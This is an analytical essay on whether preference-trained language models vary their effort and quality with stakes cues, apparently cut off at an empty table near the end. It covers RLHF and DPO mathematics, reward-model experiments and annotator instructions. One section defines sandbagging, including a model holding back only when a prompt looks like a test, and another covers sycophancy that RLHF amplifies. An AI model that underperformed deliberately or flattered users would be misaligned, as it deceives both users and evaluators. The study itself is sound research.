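# Whether preference-trained language models vary their effort and quality with context

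## Preference training and what it means for effort to depend on context

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgements. People's judgements can depend on circumstances, and a model trained on them may learn the same dependence. Its effort might then vary with context, so that it does better work when a request looks important.

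Suppose a user asks a model to find the bug in a program that calculates overtime pay. In one message, she says she is only curious how such programs go wrong. In another, she makes the same request but says that payroll runs on the program tonight and her job depends on the result. Does the model do better work in response to the second message? If so, is the reason preference training or something else in the model's history? Answering these questions requires some knowledge of how training works and a definition of "better work" that still applies in difficult cases.

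### The training stages

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the limitation: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Given the payroll question, a base model might well produce another question like it, as if continuing a page of exercises.

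Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions, after which it answers instructions instead of continuing the text. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, meaning the model just before preference training.

RLHF then runs in two steps, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these steps, together with SFT, as the standard pipeline. First, the language model writes several responses to one prompt, and people rank or compare them. The prompt, the responses and the preferred response make up one piece of preference data. A second network, the reward model, learns from this data to score any response, given its prompt. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring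 responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to the reference model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and becomes less reliable on text unlike the responses people compared.

A pairwise comparison records which answer an annotator preferred but not by how much, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. An annotator who finds the careful bug report slightly better for the curious user and far better for the payroll user records the same label both times. Across many annotators, though, a strong preference may show up as a more lopsided vote. Comparisons can also leave out what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is information that influenced the annotator but never reaches the reward model. For example, the reward model can take account of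 the user's job if the prompt mentions it, but not if only the annotator's briefing does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result with less computation. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes it as needing no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. In either method, another language model can compare the answers instead of a person. Developers often choose this option, which scales well but can pass on the judging model's biases.

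In reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, a program sets the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether the tests pass, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preference. If developers trained a model on the payroll program this way and included a midnight shift in the tests, a working fix would earn the same reward whether the user was curious or desperate.

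### How models of 2025 and 2026 combine them

Few current models follow the textbook sequence exactly. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion more, which already include instructions and worked reasoning. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then goes through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts, with rewards from both automatic checks and a judging model. The team left out the penalty for moving away from the reference model in that last stage.

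The 200,000 pairs are unusual preference data because nobody compared the two answers in each pair. For each prompt, the team took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family. Training Olmo 3 Think further to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training it on the contrast between good and poor answers improved it. The labels rest on one judgement, made in advance, about which model is better, so what the user wrote about her job cannot change them. The pairs could still teach Olmo 3 Think to vary its effort with the stakes if the larger model does more for the payroll user and the smaller one does not.

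The version of Olmo 3 without extended reasoning was trained on a more varied mix of preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO stage used 125,000 pairs built by the strong-against-weak rule, another 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The paper also reports the rate of sycophantic agreement, roughly how often a model goes along with a user who is wrong, after each stage of the 7-billion-parameter model's training. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the rule-built pairs alone. So a preference stage can produce a habit even when no judge has favoured it in individual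 answers. If a model's effort depended on stakes after DPO, that alone would not show that annotators had rewarded it.

In other pipelines, the stages are even harder to separate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that acts as its own grader and relies on only a small set of human annotations. Its developers train specialist models separately, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train a single student to match the output distributions of more than ten of them, so no single point in the process counts as "just before preference training". *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model for open-ended requests, which have no automatic check, but takes the reward model ready-made from another project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that teams in production run the pipeline repeatedly, with updated preference data and reward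 models.

### Effort, care and quality

Here, effort means how many tokens, steps, tool calls and checks a model uses to produce an output. The tokens include those a reasoning model writes before its reply. Care is the part of effort that lowers the chance of error, such as verifying a result, running a test or reporting a doubt. Quality is how good the output is, as measured by an objective test or by judges who do not see the cue under study.

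Effort, care and quality can easily vary independently. A model fixing the payroll program can reread the same lines four times and return the fix it had after the first pass, which increases effort but not care or quality. It can also keep its total effort constant but test the program on a midnight shift instead of polishing the comments. That takes more care, but it doesn't improve quality if the fix was already right. Quality can also change alone, because models sample their outputs partly at random and may find the fault immediately by luck.

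Measuring effort and quality separately is harder. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade answers from five older models, including GPT-4o, on seven scales, among them performance quality, attention to detail, and "effort and engagement". They also counted tokens. The motivation a model reported before a task correlated with judged effort at 0.31 and with token count at only 0.18, which is consistent with their view that length is a coarse proxy for effort. But a grader reading a finished answer can judge only how much effort it appears to show, not the resources used to produce it. Their overall performance score also averages all seven scales, including effort, so it overlaps with the effort score by construction.

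Whether quality improves also depends on how it is measured. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the DPO stage raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against each other, from 69.1 to 78.6. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge with fixed answers, barely changed, going from 85.3 to 85.2. Anyone testing whether stakes improve quality has to decide which kind of improvement counts.

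### Effort settings that developers offer

Users of recent models can also set effort directly. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels for its Claude models, from low to max, which govern all the tokens in a response, whether text, tool calls or reasoning. OpenAI offers levels from none to max, though the range depends on the model, and a separate "pro" mode that puts more model work into each answer. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes, which its developers evaluated with room for 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens.

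Effort settings with the same name have different effects on different models. Anthropic warns that the low level makes Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts. Changing the level on Claude Opus 5 does not reliably shorten its replies, so the visible length of an answer is a poor guide to the work behind it. Claude Fable 5 at lower levels often outperforms earlier models at the second-highest level.

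Hu and Wang (2026) independently measured a weaker effect in one model family. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, they tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six kinds of reasoning task at low, medium and high effort. Token count hardly changed between low and high effort on arithmetic. It changed somewhat more on tasks with longer reasoning, though still little compared with the differences between tasks, and accuracy stayed largely the same throughout. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting caps how much the model may write, while training determines how it allocates tokens across problems. Their tasks were short puzzles, so the result may not carry over to long agent work, where Anthropic reports skipped checks.

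The effort settings only partly determine how many tokens a model uses. Anthropic calls its levels "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and OpenAI notes that at any level its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. DeepSeek-V4 also has built-in routines that classify a request before the model answers, one by whether it needs a web search and another by how authoritative its sources should be. A remark about somebody's job could therefore change how much effort a model spends at a given level. To detect such an effect, an experimenter has to set the level explicitly. Comparisons between models can't rely on defaults, because a request with no level set runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Opus 5.

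### A definition of context sensitivity

A context cue is information in the prompt that leaves the task itself unchanged, such as who is asking or why the answer matters. A stakes cue is a context cue about what depends on the output being good. The payroll message contains a high-stakes cue and the curious message a low-stakes one. A model's context sensitivity with respect to stakes is then

S = E[Q | task, high-stakes cue] − E[Q | task, low-stakes cue]

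where Q is quality and E stands for the average over many outputs to the same prompt. Putting effort or care in place of Q gives two further quantities, which need not agree with the first.

The averages matter because single outputs vary so much. Suppose the model finds the midnight bug in 72 of 100 runs with the payroll message and 64 of 100 with the curious one (invented figures). S is then 0.08, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.066, so a model with no sensitivity would often show a gap that large. With a thousand runs of each message, the standard error would fall to about 0.02, and a gap of 0.08 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

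A positive S also does not show whether the model worked harder for the payroll user, less hard for the curious one, or both. A third condition with no cue helps distinguish these cases. Nahum and colleagues included one when they put ten different motivating or demotivating statements before each task and compared the results with those for the task alone. They used the same statements for every task, whatever its difficulty, so the wording gave no clue to the answer.

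### Hard cases

"Quick answer please" is an instruction rather than a context cue, so a model that does less after reading it is complying. An effort request, which explicitly tells the model to try hard or do excellent work, is also an instruction. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that such requests improve judged quality, but they test obedience more than sensitivity to stakes. Some cues are harder to classify. "I have a meeting in five minutes" states a fact, but most readers would take it as a request for brevity. One of the demotivating statements that Nahum and colleagues used describes the task as probably too difficult and adds that "there is no point in trying hard". Because this combines context with something close to an instruction, a drop in effort after reading it could come from either.

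A harder problem is a different task, so extra work on it does not count either. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as two operands against three, or sums with and without carrying, and the harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. This effect can mislead studies of real conversation logs. People whose jobs depend on an answer probably bring harder problems, so a model that responded only to difficulty would seem to work harder for them. The prompt for DeepSeek-V4's strongest mode on mathematics problems changes the task more subtly. Its developers added wording "to elicit deeper reasoning", and that wording gives the model more to produce by asking for a rigorous proof as well as an answer.

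A cue about who is asking can change which answer is best, even when the question is worded the same. A doctor who asks about the dose of a drug may need adjustments for kidney function, while a worried parent may need a plain figure and advice on when to call someone. If a judge preferred the doctor's version, that would not show that the doctor got better work. An experimenter can avoid this problem by scoring only what both answers must get right, such as whether the stated maximum dose is correct, or by using only tasks like the payroll program, where the same fix is right for everyone.

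If a stakes cue makes an answer longer but no better, the model shows positive sensitivity in effort and none in quality. This distinction matters because preference training can favour length. The developers of Rufus-Air compared three public preference datasets and found that, in the one with by far the longest responses, their reward model gave high scores to both the preferred and rejected answers. This correlation does not establish that length caused the high scores. During training, they deducted points from over-long answers that would otherwise have scored above zero. If stakes cues make answers longer, a reward model without such a correction, or a judge that also favours length, could score those answers higher even when they are no better.

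Finally, an answer may contain the same fix and add only warnings. Whether this shows more care depends on the content of the warnings, which a count of caveats would ignore. "I have not tested this on shifts that cross midnight" reports a real doubt that a reader can act on to avoid an error. "Please consult a payroll professional before relying on this code" could accompany any answer about payroll, correct or not. It hardly lowers the chance of error and protects only whoever gives the answer, if anyone.

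### Warranted sensitivity, unwarranted sensitivity and sandbagging

Some context sensitivity is warranted, such as checking work more when errors would do more harm. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches a fault one time in fifty. The check is worth doing whenever a missed fault would waste more than fifty minutes. A failed payroll run would waste far more than that, while a user asking out of curiosity would lose almost nothing. A good accountant would also check more for a client with more to lose.

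The model never observes the stakes, only what the user writes about them. Many people with a lot to lose paste in the program and ask their question without mentioning the stakes, and others may exaggerate them because they have heard that it helps. A model that checked its work only for users who plead would give the first group worse answers. So the quality of the work matters as well as the gap. A model that finds the bug 97 per cent of the time for the payroll user and 92 per cent for the curious one has the same S as a model that finds it 65 and 60 per cent of the time, but few people would object to the first model as strongly as to the second.

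Sensitivity is unwarranted when some users get worse work for reasons unrelated to how much harm an error would do. If a user who writes in clumsy English or mentions having left school early got a poorer fix to the same payroll program, the stakes would not justify the difference. The definition above covers such cases if the pair of cues describes the user instead of the stakes, but it does not cover every way of serving people badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers, who prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often to everyone. This harms low-income students, but a test that varied only the student's stated income might find no sensitivity, because the chatbot treats all users alike.

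Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model that could do better. A positive S shows that the model could have done better, since it did so on the same task with the payroll message, but not that it underperformed deliberately. A habit of checking less in casual conversation, picked up in training, would also give a positive S. Reasoning in which the model identified the midnight bug and then planned to leave it out of the answer would be evidence of sandbagging. An S of zero doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model could hold back equally with both messages, or only when the prompt looks like a test of its abilities, and a comparison of stakes cues would miss either. A model that does less because the user chose the low effort setting is not sandbagging, since it is doing what the user asked.

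## The argument that preference training makes effort depend on stakes

The argument joins four premises, one for each stage between an annotator's judgement and a finished model:

1. Annotators want more care when more depends on the answer.
2. The preference data contain enough prompts in which the stakes are visible.
3. The reward model learns that care is worth more when the prompt contains a high-stakes cue.
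4. Optimisation passes this pattern from the reward model to the language model.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If one of them failed, a model could still be sensitive to stakes, but preference training would not be the reason, or at least not in the way the argument describes. In DPO, which has no separate reward model, the last two premises describe a single step.

### What a comparison can teach

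Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers output y1 to output y2 for a prompt x as

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

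Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Suppose annotators sympathise with the payroll user and value any help she gets more highly, which adds some amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to her message. Then

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

and the extra amount cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, state this as a lemma. They add a second one: a term that depends on the prompt alone does not change the best policy either (a policy is a model's distribution over outputs for each prompt). The second lemma matters because some reward models learn from absolute ratings instead of comparisons. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out, ratings do teach a reward model how highly people rate the answers to each prompt on average. But the language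 model only ever chooses among answers to the prompt in front of it, so this average cannot affect its choice.

Only the difference in reward between a careful answer and a quick one remains, D = r(x, careful) − r(x, quick). If D is 0.9 for both the payroll user and the curious one, training teaches the model to be careful with everyone. For the model to learn to vary its effort with the stakes, D must differ between the two messages. In statistical terms, the reward must contain an interaction between the cue and the output.

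### Whether annotators want more care at high stakes

The premise, though plausible, may not hold, because an annotator's position differs from a user's. The annotator sees two finished answers side by side. If the model spent three extra minutes testing one, the annotator did not wait or pay for the testing, and so has little reason to prefer the untested fix for any user. Annotators could then prefer careful work as often for the curious user as for the payroll user, so the reward model would have no difference to learn.

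Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen that fits this objection. A value judgement is "basic" if it is meant to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They think that many preference queries, perhaps most, ask for non-basic judgements, since the better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education. A preference for working code seems closer to basic. Still, they cite annotator agreement of only about 65 per cent on typical comparisons, so there is usually room for a cue to change which answer annotators prefer.

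The premise is most plausible where extra care gives the reader more to read. Three paragraphs on edge cases take time, and somebody who is just curious may prefer a two-line answer. Checks that don't appear in the answer take none of the reader's time, and annotators reward them only if the answer improves and they notice the improvement. Preference training might therefore make visible care depend on the stakes without affecting silent checking.

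Annotators also guess at stakes when the prompt does not mention them. In Pitis and colleagues' model, the annotator infers a range of possible intentions from the prompt and judges each answer by its average value across that range. Most people who read a request to fix a payroll program, with no other context, will probably assume that someone plans to run it. If so, adding "my job depends on this" changes their judgement only a little, while adding "I'm just curious" changes it more.

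### Whether the stakes are visible in the data

Stakes known only to the annotators are hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average probability of beating the alternatives across all the hidden circumstances.

Suppose the prompt is the bare payroll question. Four annotators in five picture a curious user and choose the quick answer, while the fifth pictures someone with payroll to run and chooses the careful one. The reward model then ranks the quick answer higher for everyone, however much each user stands to lose, because the comparisons do not record the stakes. Training on such data changes how careful the model is overall but does not teach it when to be careful. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024)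 describe such preferences as potentially contradictory, meaning that no well-regularised reward function or policy can satisfy them all, and propose learning a set of reward functions instead of one.

Besides visible cues, the argument requires that the two answers being compared differ in care. If both answers to a desperate user include tests and differ only in tone, the label carries no information about the value of testing. The next section examines how often real datasets meet both conditions.

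### How far reward models use the prompt

Even with good data, a reward model can do well without learning the interaction. Suppose half the prompts have low stakes and half high, and annotators prefer the careful answer 60 per cent of the time in the first half and 80 per cent in the second. A reward model that ignores the stakes will predict a 70 per cent preference for the careful answer on every prompt. Compared with random guessing, this achieves about 77 per cent of the reduction in training loss that is possible with the interaction. Learning the interaction does not improve pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, because the model picks the careful answer every time either way and agrees with the annotators in 70 per cent of cases.

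*RRM* (2024) makes a general version of this objection. It argues that standard reward-model training cannot distinguish contextual signals, which make an answer good for a particular prompt, from context-free artifacts, which make an answer preferred regardless of the prompt. It proposes augmenting the training data to address this. Several experiments measure how serious the problem is.

The most drastic test deletes the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and let a reward model choose one. Average accuracy over four test sets was 64.4 per cent without selection and 66.5 per cent with it. When they showed the reward model only the solutions, accuracy was still 66.1 per cent. When they attached a different problem, it fell to 65.4 per cent. The differences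 were larger with a weaker 1-billion-parameter model, eight solutions per problem and another reward model. Selection raised accuracy from 24.8 to 35.2 per cent, but deleting the problem reduced it to 32.2 per cent, and attaching the wrong problem reduced it to 24.0 per cent, slightly worse than no selection.

These reward models worked fairly well without the problem, but a wrong problem did affect them. This may be because a worked solution usually repeats most of the problem, so deleting the problem removes little information, whereas a fix to the payroll program need not contain any trace of the user's job. The reward models were also trained on whether solutions were correct, not on preferences. The result shows that a reward model can choose well while barely using the prompt, but it's weak evidence about stakes.

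Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found contrary evidence in reward models for general requests. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random. In five models of about 8 billion parameters, the true prompt gave the highest score for 88 to 99 per cent of responses, where chance would give 20 per cent. This could have happened if some prompts attract high scores whatever the response. To check, they replaced every response with the same stock reply, and the true prompt then gave the highest score 19 to 21 per cent of the time, about chance. The reward models had therefore learned an interaction between prompt and response.

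That interaction mostly concerns relevance, however. Even a crude reward model could mark down an answer about payroll when the question was about sourdough. In all five models, replacing the prompt with one on a related task lowered scores less than replacing it with a random prompt, though in one model the difference was negligible. Rewording the original prompt accounted for at most 5 per cent of the variance in scores. A stakes cue, like a rewording, leaves the task unchanged, but it adds a fact that could affect which answer is better. None of these tests shows whether reward models treat such a cue as more than a change of wording.

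A closer test keeps the responses fixed and varies the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built 1,097 sets of four responses to the same request, differing in features such as formality, conciseness and technicality. For each response, they had a language model write a prompt that made it the best of the four. In a set on the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a community safety workshop for teenagers. Because each response is best for exactly one of the four prompts, a reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50 per cent on pairwise comparisons and 25 per cent on picking the best of four.

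The best of 24 reward models scored 69.97 per cent on pairs and 49.27 per cent on the best of four, well above those baselines but far from perfect. In many cases, the reward model's general preferences outweighed how well a response fit the request. Two models trained with DPO, scored by the reward implicit in their own probabilities, reached only about 55 per cent on pairs. Those two figures may be misleadingly low because Zhou and Li took their responses from seven other models. The implicit reward is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference model, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it is poorly calibrated for outputs the reference model would rarely write.

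Many of their prompts almost ask for a style outright. When a prompt only mentions somebody's job, the reward model has to infer that extra care is wanted, which is presumably harder. The 70 per cent figure is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well reward models handle stakes cues.

This weakness seems fixable. Pitis and colleagues generated more than 20,000 paired comparisons in which every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a model can predict the label only by using the context. Existing models did better with the context than without it but often failed to take full account of it. After fine-tuning on these pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model outperformed both GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the context-specific tests. Reward models can evidently learn interactions when there is no easier way to predict the labels. Ordinary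 preference data usually allow an easier way, so the third premise depends heavily on the second.

### What optimisation does to a difference in reward

RLHF usually maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

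π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. DPO aims for the same optimal distribution.

If the only possible outputs are a careful fix and a quick one, the formula implies that the odds of the careful fix after training are its odds in the reference model times exp(D/β). In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(D) is the odds that annotators prefer the careful fix, so training multiplies the reference odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β.

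Suppose the reference model writes the two fixes equally often. Annotators prefer the careful one 60 per cent of the time at low stakes (odds of 1.5) and 80 per cent of the time at high stakes (odds of 4). At β = 1 the model reproduces these shares, a property that *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference matching. At β = 0.2 the odds are raised to the fifth power, to about 7.6 and 1,024, so the model is careful 88 per cent of the time for the curious user and 99.9 per cent for the payroll user. If annotators instead prefer the careful fix only 40 per cent of the time at low stakes, the model is careful only about 12 per cent of the time.

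| Annotators prefer the careful fix (low / high stakes) | Model at β = 1 | Model at β = 0.5 | Model at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 80% | 60% / 80% | 69% / 94% | 88% / 99.9% |
| 40% / 80% | 40% / 80% | 31% / 94% | 12% / 99.9% |

Strong optimisation shrinks differences of degree and enlarges reversals. In the top row, which shows a difference of degree, the gap grows slightly from 20 points to 25 and then shrinks to 12. In the bottom row, which shows a reversal, it grows from 40 points to 88.

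This is a serious problem for the argument as people usually put it. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the output with the highest reward, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls preference collapse. If annotators lean towards careful work at both levels of stakes, that policy is careful with everyone and its sensitivity is zero. The effect does not need an extreme setting. At β = 0.1, the value Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used to train models with DPO, the exact optimum would be careful 98 per cent of the time at low stakes in the top row. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, goes further because it uses only the ranking. With N = 4, it gives careful work 94 per cent of the time for both users in the top row, and 6 and 94 per cent of the time in the bottom row.

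A good reply, though, is that care comes in more than two grades. Suppose annotators think two tests are right for the curious user and six for the payroll user, because reading about more than that isn't worth the time. They prefer some testing to none for both users, so on that comparison the cases look different only in degree. But they prefer two tests to six for the curious user and six to two for the payroll user, so their preference reverses. Strong optimisation would then push the model towards two tests for the curious user and six for the payroll user. The argument works only if annotators mark down additional care at some point, and do so sooner when little is at stake.

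Even this version of the argument is weaker if the reward model only half learns the interaction. In the 40 and 80 per cent case, suppose the reward model's lead for the careful fix is halfway, on the log-odds scale, between the correct value for each cue and the value for the pooled data. At β = 0.2, the trained model is then careful 50 and 99 per cent of the time, instead of 12 and 99.9 per cent.

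The reference model also limits how much optimisation can change a behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that optimisation changes a behaviour's frequency in proportion to the behaviour's covariance, under the reference model, with the exponential of the reward. For a behaviour that an output either shows or does not, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference model shows it. If the reference model already writes the careful fix 99 per cent of the time, the annotators' shares of 60 and 80 per cent raise that only to 99.3 and 99.7 per cent at β = 1. Preference training can therefore do little to vary a habit that supervised fine-tuning has made nearly universal.

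Sycophancy is also the closest parallel to the argument. The cue is a belief that the user expresses, and the reward favours endorsing it over correcting it because annotators did. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias from labels to reward to policy. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. So when annotators' preference between answers depends on something the user mentions, the trained model can learn that dependence. But in sycophancy the preferred answer reverses depending on whether the user believes or rejects a claim, whereas stakes may well produce only a difference of degree.

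### Telling a learned gap from an inherited one

A finished model's behaviour is not enough to determine where its sensitivity to stakes came from. Suppose the reward model ignores stakes and has learned only the pooled preference of 70 per cent for the careful fix. Suppose also that the reference model already chooses the careful fix 40 per cent of the time at low stakes and 60 per cent at high stakes, perhaps because people in its pretraining text take more trouble over important questions. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the careful fix by 7/3 in both cases, so the final model chooses it about 61 per cent of the time at low stakes and 78 per cent at high stakes.

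Those figures are close to the 60 and 80 per cent that resulted when annotators' sensitivity was the only cause. Here, however, the gap existed before preference training, which narrowed it from 20 points to 17. Anyone who tested only the finished model would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

Comparing percentages before and after training can also mislead. Suppose the reference model is careful 5 per cent of the time at low stakes and 10 per cent at high stakes, and annotators prefer the careful fix 90 per cent of the time whatever the stakes. At β = 1, the trained model is careful 32 and 50 per cent of the time. The gap has grown from 5 points to 18 even though the reward did not depend on the stakes. Training multiplied the odds of a careful fix by nine in both cases, but the resulting change in percentage depends on the starting point, and a model that starts at 99 per cent can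 rise by at most one point.

Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), remove this distortion. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

log-odds after = log-odds before + D/β

and subtracting the low-stakes version from the high-stakes version gives

gap after = gap before + (D_high − D_low)/β

where each gap is the difference in log-odds between the two prompts. If the reward ignores the cue, D_high equals D_low and the gap cannot change. In the example that begins at 40 and 60 per cent, it is 0.81 before training and 0.81 after. In the example that begins at 5 and 10 per cent, it stays at 0.75. But where annotators preferred the careful fix 60 and 80 per cent of the time and the reference model had no gap, training creates one of 0.98 at β = 1 and 4.9 at β = 0.2, even though the difference in percentages is smaller at β = 0.2. A change in the log-odds gap therefore reveals what preference training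 added, and the gap in the finished model does not.

The result is exact for two fixed outputs, but "careful" and "quick" are classes of answers, and the mix within a class can depend on the cue. Suppose the reference model's careful answers tend to include test results for the payroll user but only a remark about edge cases for the curious user. If the reward model scores test results higher regardless of the user, training will raise the probability of careful answers more for the payroll user, and the log-odds gap will grow even though the reward doesn't depend on the stakes. Comparing how training changes the probabilities of the same two texts under each message avoids this problem.

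The formula also describes an optimum in which the probabilities for one prompt can change without affecting any other prompt's. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and its training stops short of the optimum. If most of the preference data came from serious requests, the model might learn a general habit of care more thoroughly for prompts that sound serious, and the gap would again change without any interaction in the reward. Preference training would still have caused the change, but through uneven generalisation rather than because annotators judged care differently at different stakes.

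Strong optimisation tends to leave a model either almost always careful or almost never careful, and the log-odds are hard to estimate at both extremes. If a model is careful 99.9 per cent of the time, a thousand runs contain one quick fix on average and often none, and with none the estimated log-odds are infinite. Estimates are much steadier on a task where the model is careful between about a fifth and four-fifths of the time, under both messages and both before and after training.

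## What preference data record about stakes and other context

Some developers have published their labelling instructions, and several large preference datasets are public, so anyone can partly check the argument's first two premises, about what annotators want and whether the stakes are visible. Context can enter the data through the instructions or annotators' own judgement, or as hidden context.

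### What developers tell annotators

The clearest published rule about stakes comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. OpenAI asked its labellers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and on most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But they were to choose an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

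Under this rule, a labeller's preference can reverse depending on the question. Suppose one answer is far more useful but slightly inaccurate, and the other is accurate but thin. A labeller who follows the rule picks the useful answer if the question is about sourdough and the accurate one if it is about mixing two drugs. Strong optimisation would enlarge such a reversal.

But the rule depends on the subject of the request. A labeller following it has no reason to treat the user whose job depends on the payroll program differently from the curious one, since both ask for the same fix. A model trained on such labels would learn to be more accurate about medicine than about baking, which is a difference between tasks. It might extend the habit to any prompt that sounds serious, but the rule doesn't require that.

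The reward model also probably did not learn from this rule. OpenAI used these instructions for its final evaluations, but while collecting training labels, it had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness.

OpenAI also suggested that, in borderline cases, labellers ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. Imagining themselves as the user gives labellers some reason to consider the user's stakes. The instructions counted overly long or rambling answers as unhelpful, which discourages extra care that only makes an answer longer.

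Many of the InstructGPT prompts were too short to include much about the stakes. Half of those used to train the reward model were 64 tokens or shorter, and a quarter were 20 or shorter, barely enough for the payroll request without the user's reasons. Labellers tagged many of the prompts, marking about 26 per cent as containing explicit constraints other than safety ones and about 8 per cent as ambiguous. None of the published tags covers what depended on the answer.

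Newer standards address withheld effort directly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that a model that takes on a task should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. A model that deliberately gives a worse answer and presents it as its best is being deceptive, according to the constitution, which also lists doing careful work when nobody will check it as a mark of a good professional. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, treat high stakes as a reason to state uncertainty more openly.

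A grader who applied Anthropic's standard would prefer the tested fix for both users, so the preference data would give the reward model no difference between them to learn. A grader who applied OpenAI's would want clearer warnings for the payroll user, though not necessarily more testing. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses when generating training data, so at least one AI grader works from it. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended the document as guidance for the people who label its data. Outsiders can't tell how consistently AI or human graders apply these rules without seeing the resulting comparisons.

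### What annotators reward

Annotators may also respond to features of answers that no instruction mentions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in seven datasets without specifying them in advance. They converted the two answers in each comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recognisable components, reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant.

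The features predicted preferences reasonably well, averaging 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. In 5,000 comparisons where annotators had explained their choices in writing, a language model judged that one of the active features matched the explanation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

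Several of the features concern directness, doubt or presentation, which are the nearest these results come to care:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
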